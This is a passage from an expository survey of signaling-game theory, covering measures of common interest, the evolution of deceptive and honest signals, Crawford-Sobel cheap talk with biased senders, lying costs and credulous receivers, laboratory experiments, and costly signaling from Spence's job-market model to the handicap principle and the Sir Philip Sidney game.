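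Each step is open to doubt. The argument has no threshold for how much conflict is enough. Lies that follow a pattern still reveal the state to a receiver who knows the pattern, so frequent lying alone is no reason to stop listening. A sender whom everyone ignores gains nothing from being either informative or uninformative, so its behavior drifts. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez needed a way to measure conflict to find out how far the argument holds.

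### Counting disagreements

Their measure, C, compares how the two parties rank the receiver's acts. With three acts there are three pairs to compare in each state. Let τ be the number of pairs that sender and receiver put in opposite orders, averaged over the states according to their probabilities. Then

C = 1 − τ / 3

With n acts, the 3 becomes n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs. C is 1 if the two rankings match in every state and 0 if they are exactly reversed in every state.

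*Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) gives an example with three equally likely states. Each cell lists the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 5, 0 | 6, 5 | 0, 6 | 2 |
| **State 2** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| **State 3** | 0, 5 | 1, 6 | 5, 3 | 2 |

In state 1, both parties prefer act 2 to act 1, but they disagree about both pairs that include act 3, which is the sender's worst act and the receiver's best. In state 2, they agree completely. In state 3, they again disagree about both pairs that include act 3, because it is the sender's best act and the receiver's worst. They disagree about an average of 4/3 out of three pairs per state, so C = 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

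Skyrms's game from the previous section, in which the sender hides whether state 1 or state 2 holds, has only two disagreements. Its C is 0.78, so signals that are deceptive by Skyrms's definition don't require much conflict.

### A search through random games

Earlier work had covered only a few kinds of conflict. Skyrms looked at a handful of games, and economists had studied senders whose preferences differ from the receiver's by a constant amount (see the next section). Godfrey-Smith and Martínez sampled games at random. Their games had three equally likely states and three acts, so C could take ten values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one ninth. For each value, they generated 1,500 games with payoffs drawn from the whole numbers between 0 and 99, then used an algorithm to search each game for equilibria.

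An equilibrium counted as informative if there was mutual information between states and acts. This is stricter than requiring the signals to carry information, because the receiver must also use it. The receiver sees only the signal, so its acts can never carry more information about the state than the signals do.

The share of games with at least one informative equilibrium rose steadily with C, from a small minority at low values. The most information any equilibrium carried also rose with C, but in steps, and it was already quite high at the lowest values. The algorithm can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Every game also has equilibria in which no information gets through, so the shares measure how many games could sustain communication, not how often it would arise.

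Even at C = 1, some games have no informative equilibrium. In about one in nine games, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver can choose it without knowing the state. The 2013 article described these games too narrowly, as ones in which the whole ranking of acts is the same in every state. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith corrected this in 2015, when they found 165 games with the same best act in every state in a new sample of 1,500.

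Unexpectedly, a few games with C = 0 had informative equilibria, even though the sender's best act was the receiver's worst in every state.

### Information without agreement

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used the computer's finds as a guide to construct a simpler game of this kind. The states are again equally likely.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
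| **State 2** | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| **State 3** | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

At the informative equilibrium, the sender uses only two signals, A and B. It sends A in state 1, B in state 3, and each with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to A with act 1, and to B with act 2 two thirds of the time and act 3 one third of the time. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

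The signals' ambiguity protects the sender. If the receiver knew that state 1 held, it would choose act 3, which gives it a payoff of 6 and the sender 0. But one third of A signals come from state 2, where act 3 gives the receiver 0. After A, act 3 therefore averages 4 for the receiver, while act 1 averages 4.67 and is also nearly ideal for the sender in state 1. One third of B signals also come from state 2, so after B the receiver's favorite act for state 3 does no better than the other two acts, and all three average 2.

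The sender can't gain by changing strategy. In state 1, it gets 5 from A and would get an average of 4 from B. In states 2 and 3, either signal gets it an average of 2.

These ties make the equilibrium fragile. Every act is worth the same to the receiver after B, so the receiver can switch to doing act 1 after both signals without losing anything. Its acts would then carry no information. Neither party benefits from communication in this game, because the sender averages 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as they would get if the receiver always did act 1.

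C does not reflect that both parties find act 1 almost as good as their favorite in state 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore defined a stricter measure, C\*, which also measures whether the parties agree about which acts are better than average. For each state, they add a dummy act that gives each party its mean payoff in that state, then count disagreements as before. In state 1, both parties rank act 1 above the dummy act, so C\* is above zero in this game. But they constructed another game in which C and C\* are both zero, and it also has an informative equilibrium. Communication in that equilibrium helps both sides slightly. The receiver averages 5.05 and the sender 3.48, compared with 5 and at most 3.33 if the receiver ignored the signals.

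The sender and receiver can both gain because their total payoff depends on what the receiver does. They can rank every act in opposite orders and still share an interest in avoiding outcomes that hurt one of them a lot and help the other only a little. This shared interest is impossible in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, so one party can gain only what the other loses. Planer and Godfrey-Smith write that informative equilibria appear to be impossible in such games, but that they know of no proof.

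When one party's gain is the other's loss, the receiver's responses to signals A and B must be worth the same to it in every state at equilibrium. Let V be the best average payoff the receiver can get without information. The receiver can always get V by ignoring the signals, and the sender can hold it to V by always sending the same one, so the receiver gets exactly V at any equilibrium. Now suppose that the responses to A and B gave the receiver different payoffs in some state. Either response, used every time, would give it at most V on average. The sender could then push the receiver's average payoff below V, and so gain, by sending whichever signal drew the worse response for the receiver in each state. The original strategies were therefore not an equilibrium. At equilibrium, a signal can still affect which of several equally good acts the receiver chooses, but that choice doesn't change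 either party's payoff.

### What evolution does with these games

An equilibrium may exist without any population reaching it. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith point out that the argument about lying and listening is a prediction about change over time, so they tested it with the replicator dynamics. They generated 1,500 new games for each value of C and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for 15 million runs in total. They counted communication as having evolved in a run if, at time 1,000, the acts carried more than 0.001 bits of information about the state.

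The share of such runs rose smoothly with C. Across the ten values of C, it correlated at 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium in the 2013 study. This strongly supports C as a predictor, but only of averages over many games at each value. It does not mean that populations reach the equilibria that the earlier search found.

The article reports that at C = 0, communication continued in ten thousand out of half a million runs. However, 1,500 games with 1,000 starting points each should give 1.5 million runs. The share is 2% if the article's total is right and about 0.7% if the total implied by its design is right. None of the runs in which communication continued was settling at an informative equilibrium. Most ended in cycles, with the shares of different strategies rising and falling indefinitely. The lowest value of C at which any population moved towards an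 informative equilibrium was 0.22.

The two studies' random samples contained 24 games with C = 0 and an informative equilibrium. In all 24, some starting points led to lasting communication, but the populations never reached the equilibrium. Communication also persisted in some games with no informative equilibrium.

In a second set of simulations, individuals could mutate, switching to a random different strategy with a probability of 0.5%. Communication still became more common as C rose, but it no longer survived in any run at C = 0. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith note that their mutation was equally likely to produce any strategy, which amounts to adding noise, and that a more structured kind might have a different effect.

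### Taking turns to exploit each other

Communication can persist without an equilibrium because each side keeps adapting to the other. The simplest example is a two-state game of pure conflict, in which the receiver wins if its act matches the state and the sender wins if it doesn't. Suppose each side switches to its best reply in turn:

1. Senders use A in state 1 and B in state 2. Receivers learn to answer A with act 1 and B with act 2, and are always right.
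2. Senders swap the two signals, and receivers are always wrong.
3. Receivers swap their responses, and are always right again.
4. Senders return to their original signals, which now fool every receiver.

When the receivers then swap back, both sides are where they started. The signals carry a full bit of information at every step, although neither side is trying to help the other. The example shows why the intuitive argument goes wrong, because when signals become reliably false, the receiver does better by reversing them than by ignoring them. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith credit the example to an earlier article by Godfrey-Smith.

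One of the cycles from the simulations works in a similar way, but the senders' behavior changes in only one state. The game has C = 0 and these payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 31, 7 | 5, 71 | 17, 66 |
| **State 2** | 0, 95 | 99, 1 | 62, 23 |
| **State 3** | 57, 26 | 15, 62 | 28, 48 |

Almost all senders use B in state 1, and all use A in state 3. In state 2, most use either A or B, in proportions that keep changing, and a few use a third signal, which receivers treat like B. Receivers always answer B with act 3, but some answer A with act 1 and others with act 2.

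When few senders use A in state 2, A is strong evidence of state 3. The receiver's best answer to A is then act 2, which gives the receiver 62 in state 3 and the sender only 15, so this answer spreads. But act 2 gives the sender 99 in state 2, so more senders start using A there. Act 1 then becomes the better answer to A, because it gives the receiver 95 in state 2. It gives the sender nothing in that state, so senders there go back to B, which gives them 62, and the cycle repeats.

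The two populations circle an informative equilibrium at which about 38% of senders in state 2 use A and 63% of receivers answer A with act 2, but they do not converge to it. As they circle, the information in the acts stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith think there is also some cooperation in this cycle. No sender uses A in state 1, so a receiver that sees A can rule that state out. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith describe each signal as presenting the receiver with a bundle of states. If 44% of senders in state 2 use A, for example, A's bundle is about 31% state 2 and 69% state 3. For that bundle, act 3 is the worst act for both parties, even though it is not the worst act for either party in any single state. Calculating C for the bundles instead of the original states raises it from 0 to about 0.66.

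The payoffs support this reading. At the point that the populations circle, the sender averages 36.6 and the receiver 47.5. If the receiver ignored the signals and always chose act 3, its best choice without information, the sender would average 35.7 and the receiver 45.7. So both gain a little from communicating. But each party can change the bundles by changing its own behavior, so this common interest is much less secure than one built into the payoffs.

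### Chaos in games of pure conflict

In some games with C = 0, the strategies never settled into a regular cycle. Elliott Wagner had already found this kind of behavior in constant-sum games in his 2012 article *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning*. As Huttegger and colleagues summarize his result, there is no signaling equilibrium, but under the replicator dynamics the links between states, signals and acts keep shifting chaotically. At any given time the signals usually carry some information about the state, though the amount varies. A receiver could benefit from this information only by keeping up with the changes.

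Martínez and Godfrey-Smith describe a game with C = 0 in which apparently chaotic behavior lasted until at least time 60,000. For roughly half of that time, the signals were fully informative and the receivers fully responsive. This depended on strategies that almost died out and then recovered. When they treated any strategy with a share below one in ten billion as extinct, the fully informative periods disappeared. In a population the size of humanity, such a share is less than one person, so the result applies more to equations for infinite populations than to any real population.

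### Liars and believers in finite populations

Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, examine what happens to these cycles in finite populations. In their game, a sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if it ends up with the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. Let x be the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers. Let s and r be the stakes for senders and receivers, meaning the difference between what each gets for winning and for losing. Up to a common factor that sets the speed, the replicator dynamics are

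dx/dt = s · x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −r · y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Liars become more common when more than half of receivers are believers, and believers become less common when more than half of senders are liars. All four strategies coexist in fixed proportions only when half of senders are liars and half of receivers are believers. From any other starting mixture, the proportions circle that point forever, and the size of the cycle depends on the starting mixture.

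Suppose the stakes are equal and the populations start with 50% liars and 10% believers. Both shares then swing between 10% and 90%. A report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin when either 10% or 90% of senders are liars. It carries none when half of them are, which happens twice in each cycle.

In a finite population, chance disturbs the cycle. Vieira and Fontanari simulated players who copy a more successful player in the same role with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The populations soon drifted away from the cycle, and eventually only one sender strategy and one receiver strategy remained. The average time this took grew only in proportion to population size, so even large populations did not stay in the cycle for very long.

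The side with less at stake tends to win. If senders have more at stake than receivers, they copy successful strategies more readily, so they are likely to become uniform first. Once all senders always lie or always tell the truth, the response that exploits them spreads among the receivers. If receivers have more at stake, they are likely to become uniform first, and the senders exploit them. As the populations grow, the probability that the side with less at stake wins approaches 1.

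Communication persists in all of these outcomes. Senders who all lie are as informative as senders who all tell the truth, so the receivers' acts carry a full bit of information about the coin even when the senders win. In that case, the receivers get the answer wrong every time because they all interpret the reports the wrong way round.

Vieira and Fontanari suggest that subtle, low-risk manipulation may therefore last longer than high-stakes deception. Their model supports this only weakly, because no player ever tries a strategy that has died out. If all senders lie and no receiver believes them, a single sender who started telling the truth would fool every receiver, and the contest would start again.

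Steady mutation in a large population has the opposite effect. Adding a small, equal rate of switching between the two strategies to both equations makes the populations spiral inward to a point where half of one population lies and half of the other believes, and the reports are worthless. This fits the finding that mutation ended communication at C = 0. In games of pure conflict, then, whether signals stay informative depends on details that the payoffs don't determine, such as population size and mutation rate.

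Small populations can also keep communicating when the conflict is milder. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the state is high 40% of the time. The receiver wants its act to match the state, but the sender always wants the high act. At every equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and chooses the low act, so the average payoff is 0.48 for the sender and 0.6 for the receiver. Perfect signaling would raise these payoffs to 0.88 and 1, but it isn't an equilibrium because a sender who always gave the signal for "high" would get 1.

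In a small population with strong selection and very rare mutation, perfect signaling prevailed 57% of the time even though it is not an equilibrium, while the equilibria prevailed only 19% of the time. Honest signaling takes over more easily than cheating because a population gains a lot when it starts signaling honestly, whereas a sender who then begins to cheat gains only another 0.12. Larger populations spend less time communicating.

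### What the measure leaves out

C depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. The sender's favorite equilibrium in Skyrms's game depends on act 3 being a safe choice for the receiver in states 1 and 2. If the receiver's payoff from act 3 in those states were 1 instead of 8, its preference order would stay the same and C would still be 0.78. But the receiver would then prefer to guess between acts 1 and 2, so that equilibrium would disappear.

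More detail doesn't always improve the measure, though. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith tried giving extra weight to whether the parties agree about the best act, which seems especially important for communication, but the resulting measure predicted less well than C.

The value of information also depends on how much each party's preferences change with the state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call this contingency of payoff, or K, and measure it for each party by comparing that party's rankings of the acts in different states. K is zero if the ranking never changes, and high if acts that are good in one state are bad in another.

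The effect of low contingency depends on which player has it. A receiver whose preferences hardly vary can do well by always choosing the same act, so it has little to gain from signals. If the sender's preferences hardly vary, the receiver may still need information. The sender would like the same act every time, but some of these games have equilibria in which the two compromise. When the sender's contingency is very low, informative equilibria are more common at intermediate values of C than at slightly higher or lower ones, because at those values the receiver's preferences must vary from state to state, which gives it a use for signals. So although informative equilibria become more common overall as C rises, this doesn't hold within every type of game.

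A high C also does not guarantee that signals carry much information. In one equilibrium in the sample, they carried only 0.03 bits even though the sender and receiver had very similar rankings.

The sampling method also limits these results. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez did not try to choose biologically plausible games, and they made every payoff between 0 and 99 equally likely. The shares they report describe the range of possible games, not how often senders and receivers face each kind. Many real senders want to push the receiver in the same direction whatever the state, as when a job applicant wants to look a little better than they are, but random payoffs produce that pattern only by chance.

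## What a sender with a known bias can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender with a steady bias, like the job applicant's, can convey through cheap talk to a receiver who knows about the bias. Economists have since used variants of the model to study stock recommendations, credit ratings and central bank announcements, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe in a survey of the same name.

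### Why exact honesty unravels

In the standard version, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its act a to match the state, and the sender wants the act to be higher than the state by a fixed amount b:

receiver's payoff = −(a − t)²

sender's payoff = −(a − t − b)²

In a hiring example, t is an applicant's ability and a is the level of the job they get. If the bias b is 0.12, an applicant with ability 0.50 wants a job at level 0.62, but not one at level 0.90, because they would fail at it. The applicant and the employer both know these preferences, including the size of the bias.

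If employers believed that applicants reported their ability exactly, an applicant with ability 0.50 would claim 0.62 and get their ideal job. If employers then subtracted 0.12 from every claim, applicants would add 0.24. No correction can fix this, because whenever the receiver can work out the exact state from the message, a sender in state t can send the message for state t + b instead. The game therefore has no honest equilibrium, however small the bias b is.

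This argument works only if small exaggerations are possible. Wolitzky's (2024) course notes on cheap talk, *Lecture 4*, give an example with only four states (0, ¼, ½ and ¾). If the bias b is 3/16, a sender in state 0 does better by claiming ¼, because the resulting act is 1/16 away from its ideal instead of 3/16. But if b is below ⅛, even the smallest exaggeration overshoots the ideal act by more than the truth falls short of it, so the sender does best by telling the truth in every state.

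### What the sender can say instead

When the state can take any value, the sender can still credibly say roughly where it lies. Suppose there are two signals, "low" for states below some cut c and "high" for states above it. The receiver does best by choosing the middle of the range signaled, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high".

The cut has to make a sender exactly at c indifferent between the two signals. If that sender preferred "high", so would senders just below the cut, and they would switch. The ideal act of the sender at the cut, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two acts:

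c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.12, the cut is at 0.26 and the acts are 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at 0.26 wants an act of 0.38, which is 0.25 from both. Senders below the cut have ideal acts closer to 0.13, and those above it have ideal acts closer to 0.63, so no sender gains by switching messages.

Coarse signals work because they prevent the sender from exaggerating slightly. A sender at 0.20 would like an act of 0.32, but it can get only 0.13, which is 0.19 too low, or 0.63, which is 0.31 too high, so it truthfully reports that it is low.

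After "low", the receiver's estimate is within 0.13 of the truth, but after "high" it can be off by as much as 0.37. Claims that go against the sender's bias are therefore more informative than claims that go with it.

With more signals, the same indifference condition applies at every cut, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. With N signals, these increases alone add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1 for the ranges to fit. Three signals therefore require a bias below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24. The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias. The typical error is the root mean square distance between the receiver's act and the state.

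| Bias | Signals | Cuts | Information about the state | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02** | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 2.06 bits | 0.08 |
| **0.05** | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 1.40 bits | 0.13 |
| **0.12** | 2 | 0.26 | 0.83 bits | 0.19 |
| **0.25 or more** | 1 | none | 0 bits | 0.29 |

At b = 0.25, the formula puts the cut at 0, which leaves no room for a "low" signal. A sender in state 0 wants an act of 0.25, which is equally far from the act of 0 it would get by revealing its state and the act of ½ that an uninformed receiver would choose. Senders in all higher states prefer ½ to 0, so the sender cannot convey anything.

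Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of payoffs. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later repaired errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. Pooling is always an equilibrium, so when there are others, the model doesn't determine which one the players reach. Sobel and Crawford favored the one with the most signals because both parties prefer it on average. Wolitzky presents a later argument against pooling, based on the sender in state 0. When b = 0.12 and everyone pools, this sender wants an act of 0.12 but gets 0.50, so it would rather confess its state and get 0. The confession seems credible because the sender is known to exaggerate and 0 is the lowest state. In the two-signal equilibrium, this sender already gets 0.13, so it has no reason to confess.

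The limit at 0.25 also depends on the sender having only one thing to exaggerate. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale whatever the goods are worth, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If each good's value and the value of not buying are random numbers between 0 and 1, telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔, and the buyer benefits too.

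### Lost precision without false belief

A receiver who knows the bias cannot be wrong on average. After the "high" signal, the receiver chooses 0.63, which is exactly the average of the states that produce that signal. The sender wants acts to be 0.12 above the state, but on average they equal it. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, therefore call the sender's incentive to deceive self-defeating.

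The receiver's justified suspicion hurts the sender as well as the receiver. In the two-signal equilibrium, the average payoff is −0.035 for the receiver and −0.050 for the sender. If the sender could bind itself to report the exact state, these would rise to 0 and −0.014.

A signal can still make the receiver's act worse in a particular state. In state 0.30, the sender signals "high" and the receiver chooses 0.63, although it would have chosen 0.50 without a signal. The signal also makes the act worse in every other state between 0.26 and 0.565. But it doesn't make the receiver believe anything false. Like the empty cup in the shell game, it only rules out states that don't hold, and all three accuracy scores improve. Under Skyrms's definition, however, the signal is deceptive in some states. In state 0.50, for example, "high" is deceptive because it gets the sender an act of 0.63, which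 is much closer to its ideal of 0.62 than the 0.50 an informed receiver would choose.

Whether the sender is lying depends on the words it uses. If all senders above the cut say "the state is between 0.26 and 1", they are telling the truth. Blume and colleagues point out that they might all say "the state is 1" instead. Nearly all of them would then be lying, but the receiver would understand the claim and act just as before. Blume and colleagues still think it is hard to deny that some of these senders deceive the receiver. In states between 0.26 and 0.38, the receiver would have done better if the sender had used the "low" signal. That is a fair complaint about what the sender withheld, but the receiver's probabilities are still correct.

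### When lies are costly

Many lies are not free. An audit may expose them, falsifying accounts takes work, and some people dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost that grows with the distance between the true state and the state the sender claims. A simple version of the sender's payoff, with m for the claimed state and k for how costly lies are, is

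−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)²

Suppose first that states have no upper or lower limit, that all senders inflate their claims by the same amount d, and that receivers subtract d. A sender who exaggerates slightly more gains at a rate of 2b, because the receiver's action moves towards the sender's ideal, and loses at a rate of 2kd. These rates are equal when d = b/k.

With b = 0.12 and k = 0.5, a sender in state 0.50 claims 0.74. The receiver subtracts 0.24 and chooses 0.50, so the inflated claim reveals the state exactly. The sender gains nothing from the exaggeration but can't safely stop, because the receiver would take an honest claim of 0.50 to mean 0.26. Halving k, which sets the penalty for lying, doubles both the exaggeration and the sender's total loss from it, b²/k.

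When states run only from 0 to 1, senders near the top have little room to exaggerate. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, senders in low states exaggerate but their claims still reveal the state, while senders in high states pool on the highest claims. Claims approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, claims become extremely inflated and senders pool across much of the range.

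Lying costs also affect whether a receiver should listen to a biased expert or let the expert decide. Kartik cites a 2002 result by Wouter Dessein that a receiver prefers cheap talk to handing over the decision only if the conflict of interest is large enough. In the example with b = 0.12, an expert in charge would always choose an act 0.12 too high, which is less than the typical error of 0.19 from listening. Kartik finds that listening can be the better choice at any level of bias once lies are costly enough.

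### When some receivers are credulous

Claims do produce false beliefs when some receivers take them literally. Kartik and colleagues use the example of a financial analyst who wants investors to value a stock too highly. Some investors know about the bias and others believe whatever the analyst says. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, give a simple formula for the result. If a share α of receivers is credulous and states have no limits, the sender claims

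m = t + b/α

Suppose b = 0.12, the state is 0.50, 40% of investors are credulous, and the analyst claims 0.80. The credulous investors act on 0.80, while the others subtract 0.30 and act on 0.50. The average act is then 0.62, which is what the analyst wants, even though most investors correctly infer the state.

The credulous investors also make it possible for the others to learn the exact state. A claim above 0.80 would move the wary investors' acts closer to the analyst's ideal, but it would move the credulous investors' acts, which are already above that ideal, further away, so the analyst has a reason to stop there. Credulity therefore has the same effect as a lying cost, but here inflated claims harm the investors who believe them.

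Kartik and colleagues define deception as creating false beliefs and exploiting them. They don't count leaving someone with a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect. By that definition, the analyst deceives only the credulous investors.

In this model, warning people about biased advice can make the advice less precise. When the range of states has an upper limit, Ottaviani and Squintani find an equilibrium in which the sender reveals low states exactly and pools high ones. If fewer receivers are credulous, the sender inflates claims more and they reach the upper limit sooner, so the sender reveals fewer states exactly. Reducing the sender's bias has the opposite effect. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible case for rules separating a bank's research from its investment business. Such rules protect credulous investors, and a bank that profits from misleading those investors may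 not adopt the rules voluntarily.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments support the prediction that signals carry less information as the sender's bias grows, but people reveal more than the theory allows. In a study by Cai and Wang (2006), the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose an act higher than the state. Even when the bias was so large that every equilibrium involved pooling, senders told the truth more often than predicted and receivers trusted them more. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behavior among Taiwanese subjects in three-state and five-state versions of a related game.

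One explanation is that people prefer to tell the truth. Another is that they reason only a few steps ahead. In the second, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. Slightly more sophisticated senders exaggerate to exploit the believers, slightly more sophisticated receivers discount the exaggeration, and so on. Fully rational players would continue this reasoning until the signals carried no information, but people who stop early leave some information in their signals. Cai and Wang could classify 75% of their subjects as either one of the types in this hierarchy or a type that responded optimally to how others actually played. The most common signal was 9, the highest available, as a few steps of reasoning would predict.

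Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested the two explanations against each other with 240 students in Hong Kong. The sender saw a color, Blue or Green, and could say "Blue", "Green" or "either". The receiver then chose one of three acts, with these payoffs for sender and receiver:

| | Act X | Act Y | Act Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
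| **Green** | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

If signals revealed the color, a sender who saw Green would get 10 but could get 30 by claiming to have seen Blue. In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver ignores the signal and chooses the safe act Z, which gives both players 50.

In the main version of the experiment, 160 of the students played in teams of two. Senders who saw Blue said so 93% of the time. Those who saw Green said "either" 53% of the time, "Blue" 43% and "Green" 4%. "Either" was literally true but revealed the color, because 92% of the senders who used it had seen Green. Receivers earned 57.6 on average, about a quarter of the way from the predicted 50 to the 80 they could have earned with full information.

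Teammates exchanged written advice before choosing, which showed what they expected the other side to do. About two thirds of senders expected receivers to choose X after "Blue" and the safe act after "either". A sender who has seen Green and expects this earns more by sending "either" (50) than "Blue" (30). Senders chose the most profitable signal, given their own expectations, 85% of the time. Only 7% of senders expected receivers to choose the safe act whatever they heard. The advice mentioned payoffs in 95% of cases and honesty for its own sake in 6%.

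The students also reported the result of a private dice roll that paid more for higher numbers, with no receiver to mislead. Those who reported it honestly made literally true statements in the color game 89% of the time, compared with 75% for those who lied. But the honest reporters were not significantly more likely to name the right color. Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited reasoning is the main explanation and that reluctance to say something false plays a small role.

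The evidence for this is good but not decisive. True signals were nearly always the profitable ones too, so we can't separate the two motives from the choices alone. The written reasons can help separate them, but students advising a teammate on how to earn money may not mention that they would feel bad about lying. Blume and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which senders' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, but this could indicate either guilt or mental effort.

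Lafky and colleagues' students also played the color game only twice, without learning the results, so the study gives little evidence about what happens with experience. Other experiments have had mixed results. Blume and three co-authors found that in one game, senders in one state still got their favorite act every time in the last five of 40 rounds, although no equilibrium allows it. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private biases addressed the same receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down.

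### Reasoning and selection

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the receiver knows the sender's bias and strategy and adjusts to both perfectly, so signals can't mislead receivers on average. In an evolutionary model, receivers know neither and act only from habit. While those habits lag behind a change in senders' behavior, signals can mislead receivers on average. The rounds of exaggeration and discounting that a rational player would work through in thought instead happen over time. As in the random games of pure conflict, this process need not end at an equilibrium.

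Selection may also help determine which equilibrium the players reach, which rationality alone leaves open. Ottaviani and Squintani cite a 1993 result by Blume and co-authors that pooling cannot be evolutionarily stable in games with partial common interest when sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff only slightly. These games include a version of Sobel and Crawford's game with finitely many states.

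Selection would also change the share of credulous receivers, which Kartik and colleagues treat as fixed. With b = 0.12 and no limits on the state, each credulous receiver loses 0.09 when 40% of receivers are credulous and 0.36 when 20% are, because the sender exaggerates more when fewer receivers are credulous. Wary receivers lose nothing. If wariness has no drawback of its own, credulity should die out faster and faster. Once it is gone, nothing stops the sender from exaggerating further, and wary receivers lose the exact information that the credulous ones had made possible.

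## Which costs keep signals honest

In Kartik's model of lying, the penalty grows with the size of the lie, so a truthful sender incurs none. Biologists long favored explanations in which honest senders bear a burden too. On their view, a peahen can trust a peacock's tail because it burdens him, and she could learn nothing from an ornament that was easy to grow and carry.

### From diplomas to peacocks

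Economists had a version of this idea first, in Michael Spence's 1973 article "Job Market Signaling". Spence considered workers who produce either 1 or 2 for employers who can't tell them apart. Education doesn't change what they produce, but y units of it cost the more productive workers y/2 and the less productive ones y. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with a diploma, which requires at least y\* units, and 1 to everyone else. The diploma would raise a less productive worker's wage by 1 and cost y\*, so it isn't worth getting if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker would gain the same 1 at a cost of y\*/2, so it is worth getting if y\* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the diploma, which makes it an honest signal.

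If y\* is 1.2, the signal costs productive workers 0.6. It would cost the others 1.2, which deters them from sending it, so none of them ever bears that cost. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) point out in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* that Spence never claimed that honest senders must bear a cost.

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer males with extravagant ornaments because only high-quality males can bear such a handicap. The idea grew into the handicap principle, which holds that when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, signals must be costly to be reliable. Many biologists were unconvinced until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2020) describe how the model changed opinion, helped by Grafen's statement in his abstract that Zahavi's major claims "are thus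 vindicated".

In Grafen's model, a male of quality q who signals at strength s survives with probability qˢ, so the same ornament endangers a weak male more than a strong one. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, analyze a version in which quality runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and a male's payoff is

r⁰·³ × qˢ

Here r is the female's response, which equals the quality she infers from the signal. If the weakest males don't signal at all, the honest equilibrium is s = 0.3 × ln(ln 0.2 / ln q). A male of quality 0.5 then signals at strength 0.25 and has an 84% chance of surviving, while a male of quality 0.8 signals at 0.59 and has an 88% chance. If the male of quality 0.5 copied the stronger signal, his chance of surviving would fall to 66%. Even with the higher response from females, his payoff would fall from 0.68 to 0.62.

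Every male except the weakest pays something at this equilibrium. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

In 1991, John Maynard Smith reduced the handicap principle to a game with two states and one signal. Its name comes from the English statesman who, lying wounded at the battle of Zutphen, gave his water to a comrade whose need he thought greater. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, set out the game for any two individuals with a stake in each other's survival. With a child and a parent, it goes as follows:

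- The child is needy with probability m and otherwise healthy. Only the child knows which.
- The child can signal, which costs it c, or stay silent for free.
- The parent then gives the child some food or keeps it.
- A child that gets the food has a fitness of 1, before subtracting the cost of any signal. Without the food, a needy child loses a and a healthy child loses the smaller amount b.
- A parent that keeps the food has a fitness of 1, and one that gives it away has 1 − d.
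- Each party's payoff is its own fitness plus the other's multiplied by k, their relatedness, which is ½ for parent and child.

Suppose the parent gives food only in response to a signal. A needy child does better to signal than to stay silent if

(1 − c) + k(1 − d) ≥ (1 − a) + k, or a ≥ c + kd

A healthy child does better to stay silent if

(1 − b) + k ≥ (1 − c) + k(1 − d), or c + kd ≥ b

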